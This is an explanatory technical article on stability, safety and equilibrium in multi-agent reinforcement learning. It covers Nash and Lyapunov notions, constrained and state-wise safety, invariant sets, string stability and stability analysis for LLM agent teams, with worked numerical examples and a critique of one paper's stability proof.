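# Stability, safety and equilibrium in multi-agent reinforcement learning

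## What do stability, safety and equilibrium mean for a group of trained agents?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent may be a robot, a vehicle, a generator on a power grid or a player in a game. At each step it observes some of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to increase its total reward over time. Besides a high reward, engineers who want to use such agents in the physical world usually want the group to settle where the designer intends (stability) and never enter a forbidden condition such as a collision (safety). The vocabulary comes partly from control theory and partly from game theory, and "equilibrium" and "stable" mean different things in the two fields.

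### The game and the closed loop

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Liu and Tang, 2023) models the setting as a stochastic game, also called a Markov game. It consists of $N$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a rule for the probability of the next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. An agent that repeats its action in the same state can therefore get a different result because another agent has changed its policy.

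For robots, the joint state is the individual states stacked together. Two cars on a road, each with a position and a speed, have a joint state of four numbers. The rewards determine the type of game. In a cooperative game, all agents have the same reward function. In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game has no restriction on the rewards. Most traffic is general-sum, since each driver wants to arrive early and nobody wants a crash.

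The policies of all agents taken together form the joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N)$. Once training stops and the joint policy is fixed, nobody has anything left to choose, and the environment and the policies make up a single dynamical system, the closed loop:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi_1(x_t), \ldots, \pi_N(x_t)).$$

*Topology-Driven Anti-Entanglement Control for Soft Robots* (2026) uses the same construction in continuous time, with the rate of change $\dot{x}$ on the left of the equation. Stability and safety are properties of this closed-loop system. The reward shaped the policies but does not appear in the system. A single agent has no closed loop of its own, so anyone who replaces one agent has to examine the whole group again.

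### Three things called equilibrium

An equilibrium state is a joint state that the closed loop never leaves once it is exactly there: $x_e = f(x_e, \pi(x_e))$. A Nash equilibrium, the game theorist's notion, is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Write $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ for the discounted sum of rewards that agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ when everyone follows $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of all agents except $i$. The condition, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) states it, is

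$$V_i^{(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*)}(s) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)}(s)$$

for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$. Strictly, this defines a Markov perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium from every state and not just from the usual starting point. Every finite Markov game has at least one. Many have several, with very different payoffs. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) measures how far a joint policy is from equilibrium by adding up what each agent could gain by deviating; the sum, NashConv, is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

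The third kind of equilibrium concerns training. Each update changes the agents' policies, and over many updates the policies may converge, cycle or drift. Researchers call this process the learning dynamics.

| Question | What may come to rest | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Does the state settle? | The joint state, under a fixed joint policy | Equilibrium state |
| Would any agent deviate? | Nothing moves; one compares policies, one agent at a time | Nash equilibrium |
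| Does training settle? | The policies, from one update to the next | Resting point of the learning dynamics |

A joint policy can be a Nash equilibrium even when the closed loop has no equilibrium state. Suppose two robots patrol separate circuits in a warehouse, each with four checkpoints. At every step, each robot either moves to its next checkpoint or waits. Both earn 1 if both move and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If both always move, each earns 1 at every step, for a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. This is the highest return the game allows, so neither robot can gain by deviating and the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. But the joint position changes at every step and returns to its starting value only after four steps, so the closed loop has no equilibrium state.

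Suppose instead that both robots always wait. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that moves alone earns nothing. The return is 0, and every joint position is an equilibrium state under these policies. If the designer changes the reward so that each robot earns 1 for each of its own moves, waiting is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because each robot could gain 10 by moving, which makes NashConv 20. Every joint position is still an equilibrium state, because the robots' policies have not changed.

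Under the shared reward, if robot $i$ moves with probability $p_i$ at each step, the expected return is $10\,p_1 p_2$. Gradient ascent then raises each robot's probability at a rate proportional to the other's. If both probabilities start at 0, they stay there, but if both start at 0.01, they rise and the robots learn to patrol. Waiting is thus a Nash equilibrium and a fixed point of the learning dynamics, but it is unstable, because any increase in either probability, however small, leads training away from it.

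The example is an easy case for the learner. D'Andrea and Light (2026) argue in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that we should not expect standard decentralized algorithms to converge to a Markov perfect equilibrium in general stochastic games.

The literature does not always keep these terms separate. *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a work on autonomous driving, describes a Nash equilibrium as a "stable policy profile", where "stable" means only that no agent has a reason to deviate. *HALO* (2026), on human-robot collaboration, uses terms from Lyapunov stability theory. In its theorem, a "disagreement energy" falls to zero as training goes on. This energy is a function of the policy parameters $\theta$ and measures the gap between what each agent would learn by itself and what would help the team. The theorem does not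 describe how the robots move during a task, so it does not establish their physical stability.

### Staying near a state, and converging to it

An equilibrium state is of little use if the first gust of wind drives the agents away from it. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, give the two standard definitions for a system under a learned policy, and they carry over to a joint state without change. The equilibrium state $x_e$ is Lyapunov stable if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that

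$$\lVert x_0 - x_e \rVert < \delta \quad \text{implies} \quad \lVert x_t - x_e \rVert < \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } t > 0.$$

A state $x_e$ is Lyapunov stable if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that agents starting within $\delta$ of $x_e$ always stay within $\varepsilon$ of it. The state is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough also converge to it, so that $x_t \to x_e$ as $t \to \infty$.

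Two robots should drive 5 m apart, and their policies make the error in their spacing follow $e_{t+1} = a\,e_t$ for some constant $a$. Zero error is an equilibrium for every $a$. With $a = 0.5$, an error of 1 m shrinks to 0.5 m, then 0.25 m, and zero is asymptotically stable. With $a = 1$, the error stays constant, so zero is Lyapunov stable (with $\delta = \varepsilon$) but not asymptotically stable. With $a = 1.1$, zero is unstable, and an error of 1 cm grows to more than 1 m after 49 steps.

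Asymptotic stability requires trajectories that start near the equilibrium state both to stay near it and to converge to it. Convergence alone is not enough because in some systems every nearby trajectory converges only after moving far away, and a group of vehicles may hit a wall on the way. The definition is also local, since it covers only starting states within $\delta$ of the equilibrium state, and $\delta$ may be tiny. The region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium state, describes how large a disturbance the agents can recover from. The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory.

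A group of agents often has a set of desired states rather than a single one. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a formation only by the differences between the robots' states, requiring $x_i - x_j$ to approach a given offset. A formation pushed a metre to the left is still correct, so the robots need not move back. No single joint state is then asymptotically stable, although the set of correct formations may be. The same can happen in the space of policies. *Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) studies training as a continuous flow along the gradient and finds that, where the resting points form a continuum, each is stable but not asymptotically stable, because its neighbours are also resting points. "Stable" here describes the controller parameters during training, not the agents' motion.

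Solving a game well does not guarantee a stable closed loop. *Learning monotone game-theoretic linear MPC* (2026) studies controllers that choose the agents' actions by solving a game over a short prediction horizon. Strong monotonicity of the game guarantees that the control law is well defined, but the closed loop may still not be asymptotically stable. The paper therefore adds a penalty during learning that pushes the closed-loop dynamics towards contraction. This approach assumes that the system that generated the training data was asymptotically stable, and it applies to the closed loop only while no constraint is active.

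### Safe at every step, or safe on average

To state a safety requirement, one picks a function $h$ of the joint state that is non-negative where the state is allowed and negative where it is forbidden. State-wise safety is then the condition

$$h(x_t) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, use this form for cooperating agents and combine several requirements into one by taking the smallest of their $h$ values. For collisions, $h$ can be the distance between the two closest agents minus the minimum allowed distance. Avoiding collisions is a property of the group because checking it requires more than one agent's position, whereas clearance from a fixed wall can be checked for each agent separately.

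Much of the earlier work on safe reinforcement learning has a weaker requirement. In a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, each transition has a cost $C$, and the policy must keep the expected cumulative cost below a limit $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \le d.$$

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this limit on expected cost with a version in which every transition must satisfy its own hard limit. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, with no discounting. A joint policy that collides in 1 episode of 100 has an expected cost of 0.01. It meets a limit of 0.01 but fails the state-wise requirement, because 1 episode in 100 contains a state with $h < 0$.

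Discounting loosens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 50 counts as about 0.6 of a collision, so a policy that crashes once in 61 episodes also meets the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a widely used formulation of this kind, which limits the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states.

The two formalisms differ less than they seem to. *FISAR* (2020) points out that one can rewrite a per-step constraint as a cumulative one by assigning a cost of 1 to each violation and summing the costs without discount over a finite episode. If the limit on the expected cost is zero, the constraint is met only when violations have probability zero. The important difference is therefore whether the designer tolerates any violations. An average limit above zero is reasonable for motor wear or energy use,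 where the agents can compensate later for a bad minute, but it is a poor way to model crashes.

Two agents can compare their distance with the required one at any moment from what they observe of each other, but an agent cannot directly measure the whole team's expected cost over an episode. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the CMDP formulation forces policies to depend on the full joint state, which agents with partial views do not have.

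Even a state-wise requirement does not specify when it starts to apply. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods whose final policy is safe from methods that also keep every intermediate policy safe during training. A safe final policy is enough when agents train in a simulator, but not when robots learn on a factory floor.

### Safe now, and able to stay safe

A car drives at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 20 m ahead, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2b) = 100/4 = 25$ m, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ is the braking rate. The car has not yet violated the constraint that it must not hit the obstacle, but even with the brakes fully on it will hit it in 2.8 seconds, at about 4.5 m/s. If the car cannot steer around the obstacle, no policy can prevent the collision.

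Control theory handles such cases with invariant sets. A set $S$ of joint states is forward invariant under a fixed joint policy if the system never leaves $S$ once inside, so that $x_0 \in S$ implies $x_t \in S$ for all $t$. The set is controlled invariant if some joint policy makes it forward invariant. For the car, the states whose distance to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance, $v^2/4$, form a controlled invariant set. Under full braking, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts in the set stays in it. At 20 m from the obstacle, the highest speed inside the set is about 8.9 m/s.

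*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the constraint set, the states that violate no constraint, from the safe set, the states from which violations can always be avoided. In general, no admissible controller can make the whole constraint set forward invariant, meaning that a system starting anywhere in the set would stay in it. The paper's example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can't stop in time. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains neural networks to estimate the boundary between the two sets, because the exact calculation is too slow to repeat for every new scene a robot encounters.

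Whether a state is safe depends on the policy. If the trained car never brakes harder than 1 m/s², it needs at least 50 m to stop from 10 m/s, so many states that would be safe under a better policy are unsafe under this one.

A group of agents can stay inside a controlled invariant set by following a suitable joint policy, but a single agent that departs from the policy can take the group out of the set. Suppose two cars approach each other in a single lane, each at 10 m/s, with 60 m between them. If both brake fully, they stop 10 m apart, so the state belongs to a controlled invariant set. If one brakes and the other drives on, they collide. Relying on such a set therefore means assuming that every agent will do its part, which is reasonable for a team that trained together but doubtful for opponents.

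The sets also matter in training. Li and Azizan point out that maximizing reward from a state that no joint policy can keep safe is ill-posed, since no solution satisfies the constraint. In such states, their algorithm therefore changes the agents' objective to keeping the violation small.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists who verify programs distinguish safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Garg and colleagues apply this distinction to groups of robots. State-wise safety and keeping a radio network connected are safety properties. Garg and colleagues list reaching a goal, agreeing on a common value (consensus) and moving into formation as liveness properties, and write all three as limits for $t \to \infty$.

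Safety and liveness properties differ in whether a finite recording can prove a failure. If two drones collide, the recording up to that moment proves that they broke the safety rule, whatever happens later. Eventual convergence to a goal is a liveness property because no finite recording can refute it. A drone that has wandered for an hour may still arrive in the next minute and stay. With a deadline, such as reaching the goal within 60 seconds, the requirement becomes a safety property, because a recording of those 60 seconds can show that the drone failed.

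For a given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, asymptotic stability combines a safety property, staying within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium state, with a liveness property, converging to that state. A method built for one kind of property may be unable to express the other. For example, *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes its requirements in the safety fragment of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. That fragment can express "the agents never collide" but not "the agents eventually reach their goals".

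Experiments can only use the version with a deadline, since every episode ends. In one set of tests, *SafeDiSTL* (2026) counts an episode as a success if a payload reaches its goal without touching an obstacle. Its method had the highest success rate of those compared, averaging 35.6% with one obstacle, 16.2% with two and 3.5% with three. An episode may count as a failure because of a collision, or because the team was still under way or stuck when the episode ended.

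## How is stability around a desired state defined and proved?

Stability is a property of a particular equilibrium state, so the designer first has to choose where the agents should settle. Garg and colleagues write the usual choices for robots as mathematical limits. The same form works for generators on a power grid and for a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another closely.

| Task | Condition as $t \to \infty$ |
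|---|---|
| Individual goals | $x_i(t) \to x_{g,i}$ for every agent $i$ |
| Consensus | $\rho(x_i(t)) \to \rho(x_c)$, the same value for every agent |
| Formation | $x_i(t) - x_j(t) \to x_{ij}$ for every pair |
| Reference trajectory | $x_i(t) - x_{i,\mathrm{ref}}(t) \to 0$ for every agent |
| Grid voltage | $v_i(t) \to v_{\mathrm{nom}}$, the nominal voltage, at every node |
| Platoon | $p_{i-1}(t) - p_i(t) \to d$, a constant spacing, with equal speeds |

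In the consensus condition, $\rho$ selects what the agents must agree on, for example their heading but not their position. Garg and colleagues also list coverage, in which agents spread over a region to minimize a sensing cost. The designer specifies only this cost, which may have several local minima, and the agents may settle at a poor one.

Cars in a platoon and drones that track a moving reference keep moving, so engineers rewrite the closed loop in terms of the error $e$, the difference between the actual and the desired value. The error can stay constant while the vehicles move, and the desired equilibrium is $e = 0$ in every row of the table. For a formation, $e$ contains only the errors in the relative positions.

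### String stability

A platoon of vehicles is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass down the line. A platoon without this property can be dangerous even if it returns to its correct spacing after every disturbance. *Network Systems and String Stability* (2017) compares platoons of 5 and 100 vehicles after the same brief push on the first vehicle. The last vehicle swings much further in the longer platoon because each vehicle amplifies the error of the one ahead.

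The formal definitions compare platoons of different lengths. In simplified notation, *On L∞ string stability of nonlinear bidirectional asymmetric heterogeneous platoon systems* (2018) requires

$$\sup_i |e_i(t)| \le \alpha\Big(\sup_i |e_i(0)|,\, t\Big) + \beta\Big(\sup_{i,\,\tau} |d_i(\tau)|\Big),$$

where $d_i$ is the disturbance on vehicle $i$, $\alpha$ fades to zero over time and $\beta$ grows with the disturbance. The same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must serve for any number of vehicles. As *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) points out, this is what rules out amplification. For one platoon of fixed length, an engineer could simply pick a $\beta$ large enough to cover the last car.

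*Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (2026) proves that, for steering errors, a platoon in which each vehicle responds linearly to the one ahead is string stable exactly when every vehicle's gain is below 1. The gain is the largest factor, over all frequencies, by which a vehicle amplifies the error it receives. Suppose every vehicle's gain is 1.05 and the first vehicle oscillates by 10 cm at the worst frequency. The fifth vehicle then oscillates by about 12 cm and the hundredth by about 12.5 m. With a gain of 0.95, the hundredth vehicle oscillates by less than a millimetre.

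Whether a control strategy is string stable also depends on which error is measured. One of the strategies in the same work is string stable for the lateral error alone but not for the full error vector. The gain test assumes that all vehicles start without error and that nothing disturbs the followers directly. *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons* (2026) drops both assumptions and again requires bounds that do not depend on the platoon's length.

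### The Lyapunov conditions

Nobody can check stability by running every trajectory, because there are infinitely many. The method that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892 needs only a function $V$ of the state and its rate of change. For a closed loop $\dot e = f(e)$ with $f(0) = 0$, and a region $\Omega$ around zero, the conditions for asymptotic stability are

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(e) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \dot V(e) = \nabla V(e)^{\top} f(e) < 0 \ \text{ for } e \in \Omega,\ e \neq 0.$$

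To prove Lyapunov stability, take a tolerance $\varepsilon$ small enough that the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lies inside $\Omega$, and let $m > 0$ be the smallest value of $V$ on the surface of that ball. Since $V$ is continuous and zero at $e = 0$, some smaller ball of radius $\delta$ contains only points with $V < m$. A trajectory that starts in the smaller ball can never reach the surface of the larger ball, because $V$ would have to rise to $m$.

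To prove that $e$ converges to zero, we first show that $V$ does. Since $V$ keeps falling but cannot go below zero, it approaches some limit $\ell$. If $\ell$ were positive, the trajectory would stay in a closed region that excludes $e = 0$. In that region $\dot V$ is at most $-k$ for some $k > 0$, so $V$ would drop by at least $k$ every second and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So $\ell = 0$, and because $e = 0$ is the only state in the ball where $V$ is zero, $e$ converges to zero.

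The weaker condition $\dot V \le 0$ proves only that trajectories stay close to the desired state. *SLyM* (2026), a method in which a language model proposes formulas for $V$, uses this condition in its definition and claims stability, not convergence.

In discrete time, the decrease condition becomes $V(f(e)) - V(e) < 0$, and the same argument works if $f$ is continuous. We must also check that the next state lies where the conditions hold, because a discrete step can jump over the edge of a region, whereas a continuous trajectory has to cross the edge to leave. For the two robots whose spacing error followed $e_{t+1} = a\,e_t$, the function $V = e^2$ falls to a quarter of its value at each step if $a = 0.5$ and stays constant if $a = 1$.

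When the desired equilibrium is a set, as in a formation, $V$ must be zero on the whole set. For two robots on a line that should stay 5 m apart, a suitable function is $V = (x_2 - x_1 - 5)^2/2$. If $V$ falls to zero, the spacing is right, but the pair may still be drifting towards a wall together.

Consensus has a well-studied Lyapunov function of this kind. In the standard linear protocol, each agent moves towards its neighbours at a rate proportional to the difference. This gives $\dot x = -Lx$, where the graph Laplacian $L$ records which agents listen to which. Du and Chan (2026) recall in *Large Language Models in the Loop* that the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$, written $\lambda_2$, sets the speed of agreement. If links run both ways, the Lyapunov function $V$, half the sum of squared distances from the average, satisfies $\dot V \le -2\lambda_2 V$. Three agents in a row have $\lambda_2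 = 1$. Linking the two ends raises it to 3, so disagreement fades as $e^{-3t}$ instead of $e^{-t}$. If the network splits in two, $\lambda_2$ is zero and the halves may never agree.

### Stronger and weaker versions

Global stability extends the local definition to every starting state. To prove it, the conditions must hold everywhere, and $V$ must grow without limit as $\lVert e \rVert$ does. Otherwise, a trajectory could diverge to infinity while $V$ kept decreasing.

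Exponential stability also requires the error to shrink at a minimum rate, so that $\lVert e(t)\rVert \le M e^{-\alpha t}\lVert e(0)\rVert$ for some positive constants $M$ and $\alpha$. Under $\dot e = -e$, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.01 in 4.6 seconds. Under $\dot e = -e^3$, the error also converges to zero, but not exponentially, and takes about 5,000 seconds to reach 0.01.

With random disturbances, one common requirement is mean-square stability, whose asymptotic form requires $\mathbb{E}\lVert e_t\rVert^2 \to 0$. This can fail even when almost every run converges to zero. Suppose a radio link between two robots fails independently at half of all steps. The spacing error doubles when the link is down and shrinks to a quarter when it works. One step of each kind halves the error, so almost every run converges. But the average squared error roughly doubles at each step, because a few runs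 have long outages and enormous errors. Convergence in a typical run is therefore not enough evidence for a designer who cares about the worst runs.

Practical stability asks only that the agents reach a small neighbourhood of the desired state and stay there. If a disturbance $d$ never stops, this is often the most one can hope for. The usual tool is input-to-state stability, which Du and Chan write as

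$$\lVert x(t)\rVert \le \beta(\lVert x(0)\rVert, t) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{\tau \le t}\lVert d(\tau)\rVert\Big).$$

The effect of the starting state fades, and the remaining error depends on the size of the disturbance. For $\dot e = -2e + d$ with $|d| \le 0.1$, $|e|$ ends up at 0.05 or less. This condition has the same form as the platoon condition above, but it applies to a single system of fixed size.

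### Agents that are stable alone and unstable together

Consider two agents whose errors follow

$$\dot e_1 = -2e_1 + c\,e_2, \qquad \dot e_2 = c\,e_1 - 2e_2.$$

The constant $c$ measures how strongly each agent's error disturbs the other. With $c = 0$, each agent corrects its own error and is exponentially stable. The system's eigenvalues are $-2 + c$, the rate at which the sum $e_1 + e_2$ changes, and $-2 - c$, the rate for the difference $e_1 - e_2$. The pair is stable for $c = 1$, where the eigenvalues are $-1$ and $-3$, but unstable for $c = 3$, where they are $1$ and $-5$. In the unstable case, two errors of 1 cm with the same sign grow to 1 m in 4.6 seconds, although each agent still corrects its own error in the same way.

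When $c = 3$, equal and opposite errors still vanish, and faster than before. A test that pushed the two agents apart symmetrically would therefore not detect the instability.

To prove the stable case, take $V = (e_1^2 + e_2^2)/2$. Then

$$\dot V = -2e_1^2 - 2e_2^2 + 2c\,e_1 e_2 \le -(2 - |c|)(e_1^2 + e_2^2) = -2(2 - |c|)\,V,$$

because $2|e_1 e_2| \le e_1^2 + e_2^2$. With $c = 1$, $\dot V \le -2V$, so the joint error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$. With $c = 3$ the bound is useless, and when $e_1 = e_2$ the function actually rises.

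Jing, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Distributed Stabilizing Controllers for Multi-Agent Systems*, write a general linear team in the same way, using a matrix $A_{ij}$ to describe how agent $j$ affects agent $i$. They require the whole matrix, including the coupling between agents, to be stable, even though each controller may use only its neighbours' states.

### Vector Lyapunov functions

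A single $V$ for a large team is hard to find and hard to check. A hundred robots with four numbers each have a joint state of 400 numbers. A vector Lyapunov function gives each agent its own $V_i$ and bounds its growth by the functions of its neighbours:

$$\dot V_i \le \lambda_{ii} V_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \lambda_{ij} V_j, \qquad \lambda_{ij} \ge 0 \ \text{ for } j \neq i.$$

If each robot has four neighbours, each inequality involves 20 numbers instead of 400. The coefficients form a comparison matrix $\Lambda$, and the remaining step is to check that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts.

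The step from many inequalities to one matrix uses a result from the early 1960s, which *Distributed Coordinated Control of Large-Scale Nonlinear Networks* (2015) credits to Beckenbach and Bellman. Let $v$ be the vector of the $V_i$, so that $\dot v \le \Lambda v$, and let $r$ solve $\dot r = \Lambda r$ from the same starting values. Then $v(t) \le r(t)$ entry by entry at all later times, so if $r$ goes to zero, every $V_i$ does too.

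The off-diagonal entries $\lambda_{ij}$ must be non-negative. *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (2024) explains why. Adding a large enough multiple of the identity to $\Lambda$ then makes every entry non-negative, so every entry of $e^{\Lambda t}$ is also non-negative, and slack in the inequalities can only push $v$ below $r$. In that work, the $V_i$ are neural networks, and each agent stays inside its own set $V_i \le v_i$ provided that its neighbours stay inside theirs.

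For the two coupled agents, take $V_i = e_i^2/2$. The same inequality as before gives

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} -(4-|c|) & |c| \\ |c| & -(4-|c|) \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $-4$ and $-4 + 2|c|$. The test succeeds for $|c| < 2$, which here is exactly when the pair is stable.

The comparison-matrix test is not always this sharp. Changing the sign of the coupling in the second equation gives $\dot e_2 = -c\,e_1 - 2e_2$. The coupling terms then cancel in the sum of the two functions, so the pair is stable for every $c$. The comparison matrix is unchanged because it contains only $|c|$, so the test still fails at $c = 3$ even though the pair is stable. A negative result from a comparison matrix means only that this choice of functions did not work.

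### Why a high reward does not establish stability

None of the conditions above involves a reward. Gill and Constantinescu distinguish the learner's aim of maximizing its expected discounted return from the designer's aim of having the robot reach a goal state. One aim can be met without the other in several ways.

The reward may not be highest at the desired state. Suppose a robot should hold a spring-loaded platform at $x = 5$, where holding it at $x$ takes a force $u = x$. The reward is $-(x-5)^2 - u^2$, which penalizes error and effort. Among the positions where the platform can rest, the reward is highest at $x = 2.5$, so a good learner would tend to hold it there instead of at $x = 5$. The patrolling robots of the previous section are a more extreme case, since the joint policy with the highest return has no resting state.

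Discounting can also make it optimal to let the error grow. Jing and colleagues show that, for a linear system $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ with quadratic costs, discounting the cost by $e^{-2\alpha t}$ has the same effect as replacing $A$ with $A - \alpha I$ and not discounting. The optimal controller only has to stabilize this shifted system, so the error in the original system can still grow. Their algorithm uses this equivalence by starting with an $\alpha$ large enough that the shifted system is stable without control, then lowering $\alpha$ to zero.

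If the discount stays, the optimal controller can fail to stabilize the system. An example is $\dot x = x + u$, which is unstable without control, with cost $x^2/4 + u^2$ and $\alpha = 1$. Solving their equation gives $u = -x/2$ as the optimal controller. The real system then follows $\dot x = x/2$, and the error doubles every 1.4 seconds. From $x = 1$, the total discounted cost of this controller is 0.5. The controller $u = -2x$ would bring the error to zero, but its discounted cost is about 1.06, so rejecting it is correct under the discounted objective. At 100 steps a second, this discount is a factor of about 0.98 per step, which few people would find suspicious. Without discounting, the optimal controller for the same cost stabilizes the system.

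Even with a well-chosen reward and mild discounting, a neural network only approximates the best policy. If its output at the desired state is slightly wrong, that state is no longer an equilibrium. In the two-agent example, suppose both agents' actions have a constant error of 0.1. Without coupling, each agent would come to rest 0.05 from its target. With $c = 1$, each rests 0.1 away. With $c = 1.9$, the system is still stable, but each agent rests 1.0 away, twenty times as far as without coupling.

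### A claimed stability proof for soft robots

*Topology-Driven Anti-Entanglement Control for Soft Robots* claims asymptotic stability for a team of flexible arms trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning. The arms must work in a tight space without getting wound around each other. The argument in the appendix is meant to show that $x = 0$ is asymptotically stable under the learned policies.

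It assumes that the dynamics and the policies are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. It correctly derives that the closed loop is also Lipschitz continuous, but this does not imply stability. For example, the system $\dot x = x$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1, yet every trajectory except $x = 0$ diverges from 0 exponentially. Lipschitz continuity ensures that trajectories exist and are unique, and it limits how fast they can separate.

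The theorem that follows assumes a function $V$ that is positive away from zero, grows without limit and satisfies $\dot V < 0$. By Lyapunov's argument, any system with such a function is globally asymptotically stable, so the proof applies to the trained arms only if they have one.

The paper's candidate is the value function, the discounted sum of future rewards, on the condition that the reward is negative everywhere except at $x = 0$. There is a slip in the sign, since a sum of negative rewards is negative while $V$ has to be positive. That is easy to repair by taking the discounted cost $W$ instead. The discount does more damage. If costs fade at rate $\kappa$ and the current cost is $q(x)$, then along a trajectory

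$$\dot W = \kappa W - q(x),$$

and this is negative only where the current cost exceeds $\kappa W$. The controller $u = -x/2$ from the example above is a counterexample. Its dynamics and policy are Lipschitz continuous and its reward is zero only at $x = 0$, yet $W = x^2/2$ grows along every trajectory that does not start at zero. Two uncoupled copies of it make a team that meets the appendix's conditions on dynamics, policies and reward and is unstable.

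The main text claims a weaker bound, $\dot V \le -\epsilon V$ plus a term for the entanglement risk. That would be a form of practical stability, but the appendix does not derive it. The theorem also states that the closed loop "converges to a locally optimal policy", which confuses the motion of the arms with the progress of training.

In simulations with ten arms, the best variant had an entanglement rate of 0.7% and a task success rate of 96.8%, compared with 5.1% and 87.6% for the same learning algorithm without the additions. These are good results for avoiding entanglement, but they are not evidence of asymptotic stability, because the paper does not report whether any candidate $V$ decreased along the arms' trajectories. The stability claim would require a specific $V$ and a check that it decreases, either during training or on the finished policies.

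### When nobody can write down the desired state

The usual method fails early for a team of language-model agents, which are programs that exchange text and call software tools, because it requires choosing a desired state where $e = 0$. Five agents writing software together have no equivalent of a nominal voltage from which to measure error. Du and Chan ask what consensus could mean when agents send each other sentences instead of numbers, and what the rounding error of a sentence would be. They find heavy use of language models in multi-agent control but very little stability analysis.

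Some researchers measure whether a process settles without specifying the state it should settle in. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) feeds a model's output back as its next input and tracks the meaning of the text as a point in space. With the same model, repeated paraphrasing brings the texts closer together, but repeated negation never settles. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses measures of growth and recurrence from dynamical systems as diagnostics, not as proof that an attractor exists.

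*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) uses "stability" more loosely. Two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their behaviour counts as more stable when it varies less, as measured by root-mean-square error. Two agents that betray each other in every round would therefore count as very stable.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) comes closer to the classical definition. It models a large population with equations for the share of agents in each of several classes, finds the fixed points, and calls one stable if the largest eigenvalue of the system linearized around it is negative. This establishes stability within the model, but the fixed points follow from the equations and are not chosen, so a stable one may be a state the designer wanted to avoid.

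A designer can also define the target implicitly. *TacoMAS* (2026) changes the members and connections of a team while it works on a query. Its Lyapunov function adds the distance from the nearest locally optimal team to the gap between current and best achievable performance, so it is zero at the target by construction. Evaluating it requires knowing the optimal teams, so it can be used in a proof but not to monitor a running system. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) uses half the sum of the agents' squared state vectors, the same form as $V$ for the two coupled agents. It lists smoothness, positivity and unlimited growth as the standard conditions, but this function meets them whatever the agents do. To prove stability, one must also show that the function decreases along trajectories, which depends on the dynamics.

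In Du and Chan's proposal, the language model only adjusts settings such as goals or thresholds, while a conventional controller runs the fast control loop that moves the machines. If that controller is input-to-state stable and the model's errors are usually small, the machines should end up near where the ideal settings would have put them. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and it assumes that ideal settings exist. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a sufficient condition for stability, but only for a single agent in a feedback loop. It leaves the multi-agent case open, partly because the condition may then depend on quantities that different agents control, such as how fast each one adapts.

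*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a candidate function but deliberately does not claim or prove stability. The function is the squared distance from a hypothetical "contaminated equilibrium" at which the agent should not settle. The paper makes no stability claim because the true state space of a deployed system, and the rule that moves it from one state to the next, were not accessible.

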